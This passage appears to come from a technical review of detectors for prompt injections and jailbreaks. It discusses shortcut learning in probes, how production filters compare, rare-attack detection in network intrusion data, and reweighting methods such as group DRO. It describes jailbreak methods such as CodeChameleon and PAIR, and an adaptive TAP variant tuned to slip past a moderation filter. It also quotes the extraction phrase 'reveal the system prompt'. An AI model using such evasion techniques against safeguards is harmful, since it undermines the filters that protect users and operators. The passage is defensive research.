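Several datasets in Fomin's benchmark contained only attacks and several others only harmless prompts, so the probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. Fomin trained a linear classifier on them and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. If $w_j$ is feature $j$'s weight after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

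$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.3. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

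Removing all the identified shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not conclude that shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule them out, though, because the autoencoder had 131,072 features, and many of those left in could carry the same information about a prompt's source as the 14 that Fomin removed. None of seven attempted fixes closed the gap.

A more direct test changes the prompts but not the detector. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on one set of harmful questions and one set of harmless instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same sources. On AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used in training, the probes caught 0% to 43% of the harmful requests, depending on the language model and the training set.

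The researchers then found that the probes had learned to treat a style of phrasing as a sign of harm. Simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases also did well on the familiar sources, in most cases with over 95% accuracy, so a high score there doesn't require recognizing harm. Next, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless questions correctly. When the researchers reworded a sample of them without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

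This is stronger evidence for shortcuts than Fomin's ablation is against them, because changing the phrasing changed the verdict even when the content stayed harmless. It doesn't show how much of the drop on new datasets comes from phrasing. Wang and colleagues also used a narrow training set, with at most 500 prompts from each of two sources. With Llama-3.1-8B, their better probe caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, while Fomin's probe, trained on many sources, caught 91% and 43%. The classifiers differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on more sources helps more on some datasets than on others.

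The language models themselves did much better than the probes. Asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, they identified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Both datasets are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, the probes' failures don't mean that the models cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Do production filters have the same gaps?

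Fomin compared the probe with PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, two models Meta released for screening prompts, and with Llama-as-judge, which is Llama-3.1-8B instructed to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate matched the other detector's, and tested the probe only on datasets it was not trained on. The table shows the share of attacks caught in four categories.

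| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama-as-judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
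| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Each of the three other detectors was strong in one category and weak in at least one other. Llama Guard caught nearly all the harmful requests but fewer than one in six password extraction attempts. This is partly because Meta built it to moderate conversations, so its low scores elsewhere don't show how it handles attacks that were simply missing from its training data. PromptGuard 2 caught every extraction attempt, but those attempts all shared one system prompt, which the detector may have reacted to. The probe's results were more even across categories at the higher false positive rates, but at 0.4% it missed most attacks in every category.

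*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested six filters on ten published jailbreak methods, starting from 417 harmful requests and applying the filters to both the prompts and the language models' answers. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. The paper concludes that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice, because it attacked language models without filters.

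Counting an attack as detected when at least one filter flags it is a generous standard. One of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in the test, so its near-perfect detection means little. The other filters missed some attacks. On prompts aimed at the language model Mistral-7B, OpenAI's moderation service flagged every prompt from one method but only 3% of those from CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a programming task. InjecGuard flagged every CodeChameleon prompt but only 28% of those from PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

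The best counter-evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the researchers used as a filter without training it for the task. When it checked both the prompt and the answer, fewer than 5% of the attacks got through in most cases. It also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, but the researchers had matched these to the harmful ones by topic, so it would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. A capable general model may therefore miss fewer kinds of attack than a small classifier trained on a list of attacks.

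All ten methods were already public, and the main tests did not adapt them to the filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed a method called TAP so that it kept searching until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The filter's performance against the standard attack was therefore a poor guide to its performance against a version tuned to evade it.

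### Rare attacks in network traffic

Of these studies, only Akhi's varied how common an attack type was in training, and only for obfuscated and split prompts. Network intrusion data has long had classes of very uneven size. The best-known example is the dataset for the KDD Cup 1999, a contest to classify connections in a simulated US Air Force network. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic, made up 79% of the training sample. The two very rare categories were remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights.

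*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) includes the winning entry's predictions. The last column below, calculated from these predictions, counts an attack as flagged even if the classifier put it in the wrong attack category.

| Category | Share of training sample | Share of test set | Correctly categorised | Flagged as any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 79.24% | 73.90% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
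| Probing | 0.83% | 1.34% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| Remote-to-local | 0.23% | 5.20% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| User-to-root | 0.01% | 0.07% | 13.2% | 26.3% |

The winning entry flagged 92% of all attacks in the test set. Remote-to-local attacks made up 6% of the total but 71% of those it missed. Contestants had good reason to care about these attacks, because the scoring penalised missing one twice as heavily as missing a denial-of-service attack.

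Two factors besides attack frequency may have affected the results in the table. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, which describes the task, states that the training data had 24 attack types and the test data had 14 more, so some of the failures involve unseen attacks. The two rare categories were also harder to detect. Flooding and probing produce many connections in a short time, whereas remote-to-local and user-to-root attacks usually involve a single connection and are hidden in the contents of its packets.

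Training frequency didn't predict which of the two rare categories the winner would detect better. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports 999 remote-to-local training examples and 52 user-to-root examples, yet the winner did worse on remote-to-local attacks. The method also mattered. A simple entry that gave each connection the label of its most similar training example recognised 0.6% of remote-to-local attacks, compared with the winner's 8.4%.

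Later results on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the data, are also mixed. Its classes are better balanced, but *A Robust Comparison of the KDDCup99 and NSL-KDD IoT Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) reports that a neural network trained on it detected 0.73% of remote-to-local attacks and no user-to-root attacks, compared with 2.5% and 13% for one trained on the original data. By contrast, *Deteccion de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025) reports that an ensemble of decision trees detected almost 90% of the rarest class in NSL-KDD without rebalancing. Rare classes are evidently not always hard to detect, though a high detection rate means more when the test includes new attack types, as the 1999 contest did.

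Results on newer datasets show that high overall accuracy can hide poor detection of rare classes. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that the best single model was 99.5% accurate on real network traffic, but its average detection rate was 75.2% on classes that each made up less than 5% of the data. A majority vote of several models was equally accurate overall, but its detection rate on those rare classes was only 58.9%.

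To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers need to keep the attack type fixed and change how much it counts in training. *From Detection to Response* (2026) comes close to this. In one of its datasets, denial-of-service attacks were only 0.64% of the samples, and the detector caught 0.30% of them. With four measures to counter the imbalance, it caught 97.6%. The training examples must have contained enough information to recognise the attack, so low frequency alone can push detection close to zero. The near-zero detection also reverses the 1999 result, in which denial of service was the most common attack and the easiest to detect. However, the paper tested the four measures together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

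*Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on 10,000 harmless connections and varied the number of examples of each attack class from 10 to 160. It balanced the classes within each training batch, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of having few examples rather than the effect of low weight. The table shows results for the paper's own model on a dataset with 11 attack classes. Recall is the share of each class that the model labelled correctly, averaged over all 12 classes, including harmless traffic.

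| Training examples per attack class | Average recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.8% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 0.24% |
| 40 | 87.6% | 0.33% |
| 80 | 91.6% | 0.60% |
| 160 | 92.4% | 0.56% |

With 16 times as many examples, the average error rate fell from 24.2% to 7.6%. Most of the drop came by 80 examples. False positives increased over the same range, so part of the extra detection may come from flagging more traffic overall.

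Much of this improvement was in telling one type of attack from another. When Wilkie and colleagues tested only whether a connection was an attack, recall averaged over harmless and malicious traffic was already 98.2% with 10 examples per class and rose to 99.5% with 160. This easier test gives most weight to the attack classes with the most test examples, so recall could be high even if the classifier failed on a small class.

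*DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. A standard neural network had a macro-F1 of 0.632 with 50 examples per attack class and at best 0.869 with 10,000. Macro-F1 scores each class on the share of its examples the detector finds and the share of alarms for that class that are correct, then averages the scores across classes. Most of the methods tested already caught a large share of attacks with few examples, so the difference came mainly from false positives and from confusing one attack family with another. A shortage of examples may therefore harm a detector less if it only has to raise an alarm than if it must also name the attack.

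### How little a small test proves

Rare attacks often have few test examples as well as few training ones. *ST-GAT* (2026) reports perfect scores for a network intrusion detector on one class of denial-of-service attack, based on nine test examples. The paper advises caution about its rare-class scores.

Suppose a detector's true miss rate on an attack type is $m$. It gets through $n$ independent test examples without a miss with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

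$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10 examples, this gives 26%, so a detector that misses a quarter of all such attacks could plausibly pass the test. For the nine examples in *ST-GAT*, the bound is 28%. A developer needs 59 examples without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. When $n$ is above about 30, $3/n$ approximates the bound well.

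Scores between 0% and 100% are just as uncertain when the test is small. Akhi's detector caught an average of six of the eight attacks in other languages, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 97%. Akhi calls these results indicative only. Wilkie and colleagues left the two rarest attack classes out of their study because the scores would have been too noisy. That was sensible, but it means one of the better experiments on the number of examples doesn't cover the rarest attacks.

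Showing that a detector is bad takes far fewer examples than showing that it is good. The 1999 test set had only 228 user-to-root attacks, and the winner categorised 30 of them correctly. Allowing for chance, its true rate of correct categorisation was probably between 9% and 18%. Even ten misses in ten examples would be enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that a detector misses at least 74% of such attacks.

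The formula assumes independent examples, but attack datasets often contain many near-copies. Elkan notes that only 77,291 of the 311,029 test examples in the 1999 contest were distinct. Akhi built the 300 obfuscated test prompts from six opening phrases and five encodings, which make 30 combinations. ProtectAI v2 caught all 300. If the prompts were independent, its miss rate on them would be at most 1%. If detection depends only on the combination, the test has effectively 30 examples and the bound is 9.5%. If detection depends only on the encoding, the test has effectively five examples and the bound is 45%.

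## Do more examples or more weight for rare attacks fix the drop?

A few dozen examples can restore detection of a rare attack, but they can also make the detector flag harmless inputs that look similar. Giving the existing examples more weight takes less work but is less reliable. It can stop having an effect once the model fits every training example, and it can't help with an attack type that has no examples. The best results come from methods that adjust the weights during training and keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly.

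### What 24 added examples did

Akhi first gave the detector more training data of the familiar types, which made no consistent difference. Accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts and 75.5% with all of them. A larger model didn't help either. Akhi then added 15 obfuscated and 9 split prompts to the training data and tested the detector on the remaining prompts of those two types, together with 418 harmless ones. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 examples instead gave about the same accuracy, 95.7% and 95.5%.

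With so few examples, the detector might have memorised their wording. To check, Akhi ran a test in which the attacks shared no opening phrases, encodings, connecting words or variable names with the added examples. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack.

However, the detector had learned in large part to treat encoded text as an attack. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts with structures that were not in the dataset, such as binary code or an instruction split across several data fields. Half of them carried a harmless instruction.

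| Prompts with new structures | Classified correctly, no added examples | Classified correctly, 24 added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

Accuracy across all encoded prompts fell from about 58% to 53%. The detector now flagged 96% of the malicious ones and 91% of the harmless ones, so its output depended almost entirely on the encoding rather than the instruction. This problem did not show up in the 96.5% result because that test contained no harmless encoded or split prompts.

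The training data contained none either, so encoding was a perfect predictor of the label. Suppose a model can tell that a prompt is encoded but can't read it. If the training sample has $a$ malicious and $h$ harmless encoded prompts, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives every encoded prompt an attack probability of

$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

With 15 malicious prompts and no harmless ones, this is 100%. With 15 of each, it is 50%, and the model can reduce its loss further only by using the content of the prompts or memorising them.

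The harmless counterparts should therefore match the attacks in everything except intent. They should use the same encodings, opening phrases and ways of splitting text, but contain an instruction such as "keep the reply brief" instead of "reveal the system prompt". Akhi had already matched the position of instructions by placing both harmless and malicious ones inside and after the quoted documents, and a rule based on position alone was right only 54.4% of the time.

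Akhi plans to add harmless encoded and split prompts in future work, so their effect is still unknown. They may not be enough if the detector cannot read the encodings. Without the shortcut, the detector would then have no way to recognise encoded attacks, and the developer would have to decode the text before passing it on.

### Oversampling and importance weighting

A developer who can't get more examples of rare attacks can make the existing ones count for more. Oversampling draws rare examples more often during training, while importance weighting multiplies their loss. Both have the same effect on the average gradient. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) define an example's weight as its probability where the model will be used divided by its probability in the training data.

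A common choice is to give every group the same total weight. In Akhi's extended training sample, the attacks would form three groups: 2,002 familiar ones, 15 obfuscated and 9 split. Each obfuscated prompt would then count 133 times as much as a familiar attack, and each split prompt 222 times as much.

This works as intended when a model cannot fit everything. With equal weights, the earlier detector with a fixed false-alarm budget would divide that budget evenly and catch 71% of each attack type, instead of 99.9% of one and 5.3% of the other.

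That choice is unnecessary when a network can fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The effect of the weights also faded on a text task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

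A one-dimensional example shows why this happens. Suppose the rare attack closest to the decision boundary is at 0 on some feature, the closest harmless input is at 1, and the model puts its boundary at $b$. Let $s$ be the scale of the model's scores. When scores are large, the cross-entropy of a correctly classified example is close to $e^{-s \times \text{distance from the boundary}}$. If the attack has $\rho$ times the weight of the harmless input, the total loss and the best boundary are approximately

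$$\rho\, e^{-sb} + e^{-s(1-b)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln \rho}{2s}$$

With $\rho = 100$ and $s = 10$, the boundary is at 0.73, so the model also catches variants of the attack that lie some way towards the harmless input. But larger scores always reduce the loss on examples that the model already classifies correctly, so $s$ keeps growing. At $s = 100$ the boundary is at 0.52, and it continues to approach the midpoint, which depends on the positions of the closest examples and not on their weights.

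Earlier proofs of this effect covered only linear networks. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that ordinary networks behave similarly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides more theory.

The effect of importance weights fades only if the model fits all the training examples and training continues long enough. A penalty on large network weights limits $s$, so the importance weights keep some influence. But the developer then has to tune the penalty to get the intended weighting, and the penalty has no obvious connection to how much a rare attack matters. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't preserve the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal activations, kept some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

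Developers often train prompt-attack detectors too briefly for the effect of weighting to disappear. In the sentence task, the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune such models for three or four passes, and Akhi used two. Weighting may therefore still change a detector's behaviour, but the result will depend on when training stops.

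Removing examples of the common class had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, probably because it changes which examples lie near the boundary. They suggest it as an alternative for large training sets. It would be drastic for very rare attacks, because a developer would have to discard over 99% of the familiar attacks to match the number of obfuscated prompts in Akhi's case, which is 15.

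### Weights that change during training

Changing the weights as training proceeds does not necessarily avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied every method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including those that choose new weights at each step. For a linear model with parameters $\theta$ and squared loss, one step is

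$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, x_i \left(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ the current weight of example $i$. Whatever the weights are, the step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to $\theta$. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one total combination fits all the labels. Every method that reaches zero training error from the same starting point therefore ends with the same model as ERM. Training does reach zero error if the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small enough.

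Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same model. The researchers extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models. Penalizing large model weights helps only if the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit the training data significantly worse. Real networks have limited width and can change their features during training, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how a particular detector will behave.

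Training against the worst reweighting of individual examples, which requires no attack-type labels, does not protect rare attacks. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows why this method fails in classification. Suppose an adversary can at most double the weight of any example. A detector with a 4% error rate then has a worst-case rate of 8%, and one with 6% has a worst-case rate of 12%. The detector with fewer errors still ranks higher because the worst case depends only on how many examples a detector gets wrong, so missing 40 rare attacks counts the same as missing 40 common ones.

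Their proof covers a broad family of limits on the reweighting, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of counting errors, and Hu and colleagues prove that even then, a model with unlimited data and flexibility can still be the best classifier for the original training distribution. With a finite sample and a yes-or-no task, the method is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers. To protect rare attacks, a training method needs some information about which examples belong together.

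### Group DRO

Group DRO gets this information from group labels. If $L_k$ is the average loss on group $k$, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_k$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest loss. For a detector, harmless inputs should form one or more of the groups. Otherwise, flagging everything would be a perfect solution.

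Sagawa and colleagues alternate between updating the group weights and updating the model:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_k q_k \nabla L_k(\theta)$$

$\eta$ controls how fast the group weights change, and $\alpha$ how fast the model does. Suppose the losses are 0.1 on harmless inputs, 0.2 on a common attack and 2.0 on a rare one, with equal starting weights and $\eta = 0.5$. The update multiplies the three weights by 1.05, 1.11 and 2.72, then rescales them to add up to 1. The rare attack's weight rises from 33% to 56%, and if the losses stay the same, the next update raises it to 76%. As the model improves on the rare attack, its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly, or shrinks once another group has a higher loss.

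The algorithm estimates the losses from small samples and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier version prioritized the group with the highest loss at each step and was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues prove that their gradual version converges when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss isn't convex.

Group DRO has the same weakness as other weighting methods, because once a network fits all its training data, even the worst group's training loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with either a strong penalty on large network weights or early stopping. They used the Waterbirds and CelebA images and a text task called MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its rare groups are those in which a word such as "never" points to the wrong answer.

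| Dataset and training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
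| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

These are accuracies on new examples. Group DRO did much better when it could no longer fit the training data perfectly, which is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theory. But a stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the task.

The table overstates group DRO's advantage over ERM because the same settings made ERM worse on both image tasks. A fairer comparison tunes each method separately and includes oversampling that draws from every group equally often.

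| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, oversampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, simple oversampling gave more than 85% of the improvement. On the text task it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it emphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO helped on all three tasks, but its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's. One text dataset is little evidence about prompt attacks, but it shows that weights based only on frequency can be wrong.

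There may be no fixed weights that work. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which a compromise model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting selects one of two specialised models with a worst-case loss of 1.0. If a specialised model has a loss of 0 on one point and 1.0 on the other, its average is 0.5, so even equal weights select it over a compromise with 0.6 on both. For convex losses, suitable weights exist, but finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

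Small groups need an additional correction because their training loss underestimates their loss on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues add their rule-of-thumb gap to each group's loss and minimise the largest value of

$$L_k(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the group. With $C = 1$, an attack type with 9 examples would take priority over one with 2,002 until its training loss was 0.31 lower. With the strong penalty, this correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it added only 1.1 points. If $C$ is too large, the small groups do better than they need to and the large ones suffer.

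These experiments don't show whether group DRO works for the rarest attacks. The smallest group in the three datasets had 56 examples, whereas Akhi added 9 split prompts. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that group DRO can overfit small groups. It proposes training the network's features on one part of the data and its classification layers on another, a method that compared favourably with group DRO on image and text benchmarks.

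The developer also needs enough rare examples in the validation data to choose the penalty, the stopping time and $C$ reliably.

### When the examples have no group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Developers who build attacks from templates already have these labels, but those who collect prompts from users do not. Delzer and Bender found that this requirement limits the practical use of many such methods. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the automated tool they tested performed poorly when group sizes were very uneven.

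*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels. It first trains a model with ERM and regularisation, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should include many of the rare examples where the shortcut fails. Only a small validation set needs group labels.

The first model therefore has to be poor enough to make informative mistakes. If it memorises all the rare attacks in the training data, the second model will have no missed rare attacks to emphasise. Some of the examples the first model gets wrong may also be mislabelled, and these would then count for more in the second round.

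### Worst-class training and weights on attacks

Pethick and colleagues applied a similar idea to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, to narrow the gap between the average and the worst class. At each step, their method picks a class at random, favoring classes that have had high losses, and trains on an attacked image from that class. Half of the probability is always spread evenly, so each of the ten classes has at least a 5% chance of being picked. Without this minimum, the method could stop sampling a class and not detect a rise in its loss.

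| Training method | Average accuracy under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| More weight on individual images with high loss | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| More weight on classes with high loss | 50.1% | 32.0% |

The worst class gained 8.5 points while the average lost 1.2. Giving more weight to individual difficult images made almost no difference, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that robustness to reweighting needs groups. But the groups here are object classes, all equally common and facing the same kind of attack, so the experiment is evidence about difficult groups and not about rare attacks.

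Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, weighted the attacks themselves. They trained a small network on handwritten digits altered by several image transformations and one adversarial attack. At each step, their method drew one of these according to the weights, and it raised the weights of those that caused high losses. A penalty kept the weights from collapsing onto a single attack, so the objective lay between the average and the worst case. The network's average accuracy across attacks was higher than when training drew them equally often. The researchers did not report accuracy on the worst attack, so the result doesn't show whether the method reduced worst-type risk.

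### When a rare attack changes

Attackers can also vary a rare attack after training, for example by rewording it. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) tested group DRO in a comparable situation. In its version of CelebA, the blond men in the training and validation images wore no glasses, while all those in the test images did. Group DRO was 92.7% accurate on average but 59.2% accurate on the worst group. In a similar test on toxic online comments, its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%.

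Their own method allows for changes within a group by training on the most damaging small shifts in the network's internal features. It learns the size of these shifts, and how far the group weights may move from equal, by minimising the worst group's loss on validation data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.8% on CelebA and 57.4% on the comments, but average accuracy fell by 2.6 and 9.3 points respectively.

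Without the feature shifts, the method kept most of this improvement, reaching 77.0% on CelebA and 57.9% on the comments. It also fits most of the network to the validation data, which standard group DRO uses only to choose settings, so some of the gain may come from training on more data.

Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst group's error. Its statistical terms shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the smallest group, in both the training and the validation data. One attack type with very few examples can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole classifier, however much data the other types have.

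### Seven attempts on prompt-attack data

Fomin tested seven ways to improve a probe's detection on datasets left out of its training. Four of them reweight the training examples. The table shows how each changed the overall result, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Reweights examples? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | Yes | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | Yes | −0.5 |
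| Balance the attack categories | Yes | −0.8 |
| Balance harmless and malicious prompts | Yes | 0.0 within each dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Train features that don't reveal the dataset | No | +0.4 |
| Remove 16 directions that identify the dataset | No | −1.75 |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | No | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap of 8 points or more between familiar and left-out datasets. Balancing harmless and malicious prompts was unlikely to help, because the original probe already balanced them.

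A likely reason reweighting failed here is that the left-out dataset had no training examples to weight. The fading effect that Byrd and Lipton described is probably not the cause. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, trained on far more prompts than it had input features, so the example weights should have kept some influence. Weighting prompts inversely to dataset size also magnifies the peculiarities of small datasets. Each of HarmBench's 400 prompts counts 37.5 times as much as one of the 15,000 from BIPIA, a set of indirect injections.

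Fomin did not test group DRO or *Just Train Twice*. Both rely on groups or mistakes within the training data to reveal the shortcut, but here the shortcut was the dataset's identity.

The three other interventions changed the features the probe could use. Removing the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections hidden in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points. Fomin infers that the directions identifying a dataset partly overlap with those identifying an attack, so removing the shortcut can also remove information the detector needs.

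## Can one classifier resist several kinds of attack at once?

Oversampling and group DRO assume that some model could do well on every attack type if training gave each type enough weight, but such a model may not exist. If a model can only resist one type by relying on a feature that another type can change, no amount of data will produce a model that resists both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens in a simple artificial task. The conflict is milder on real images, where their classifiers trained on several types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than classifiers trained on each type alone, but did far better when the attacker could choose the type. Experiments have not yet shown such a conflict in text detectors.

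### Four ways to alter an image

Image researchers define attack types by how much the attacker may change. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. Tramèr and Boneh used these limits:

- A small-change attack (known as $\ell_\infty$) may alter every number, but none by more than 4.
- A few-pixel attack ($\ell_1$) may alter any number by any amount, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2,000. That is enough to turn about eight numbers from 0 to 255. A small-change attack can add up to 12,288, so neither limit contains the other.
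- A rotation attack turns the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels in each direction.

The experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also included an intermediate attack ($\ell_2$), which limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The rotation attack comes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017). They found that the best image classifiers of the time were vulnerable to it, and that adding altered copies of the images to the training data helped relatively little.

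### A task in which no classifier resists both types

In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a classifier must predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which usually equals $y$ and otherwise equals $-y$. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

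Suppose there are 400 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$, and the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time. Each weak feature alone predicts the label with 54% accuracy, but their sum has mean $40y$ and standard deviation 20, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time. A classifier could use either the strong feature or the sum.

Now let a small-change attack move every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.2$, and let a few-feature attack make changes that add up to 2. The accuracies are:

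| Classifier | No attack | Small-change attack | Few-feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% |

Changing every feature by 0.2 can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign, but it can shift the sum of the weak features by 80. The few-feature attack can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but using the same budget on the weak features shifts their sum by only 2.

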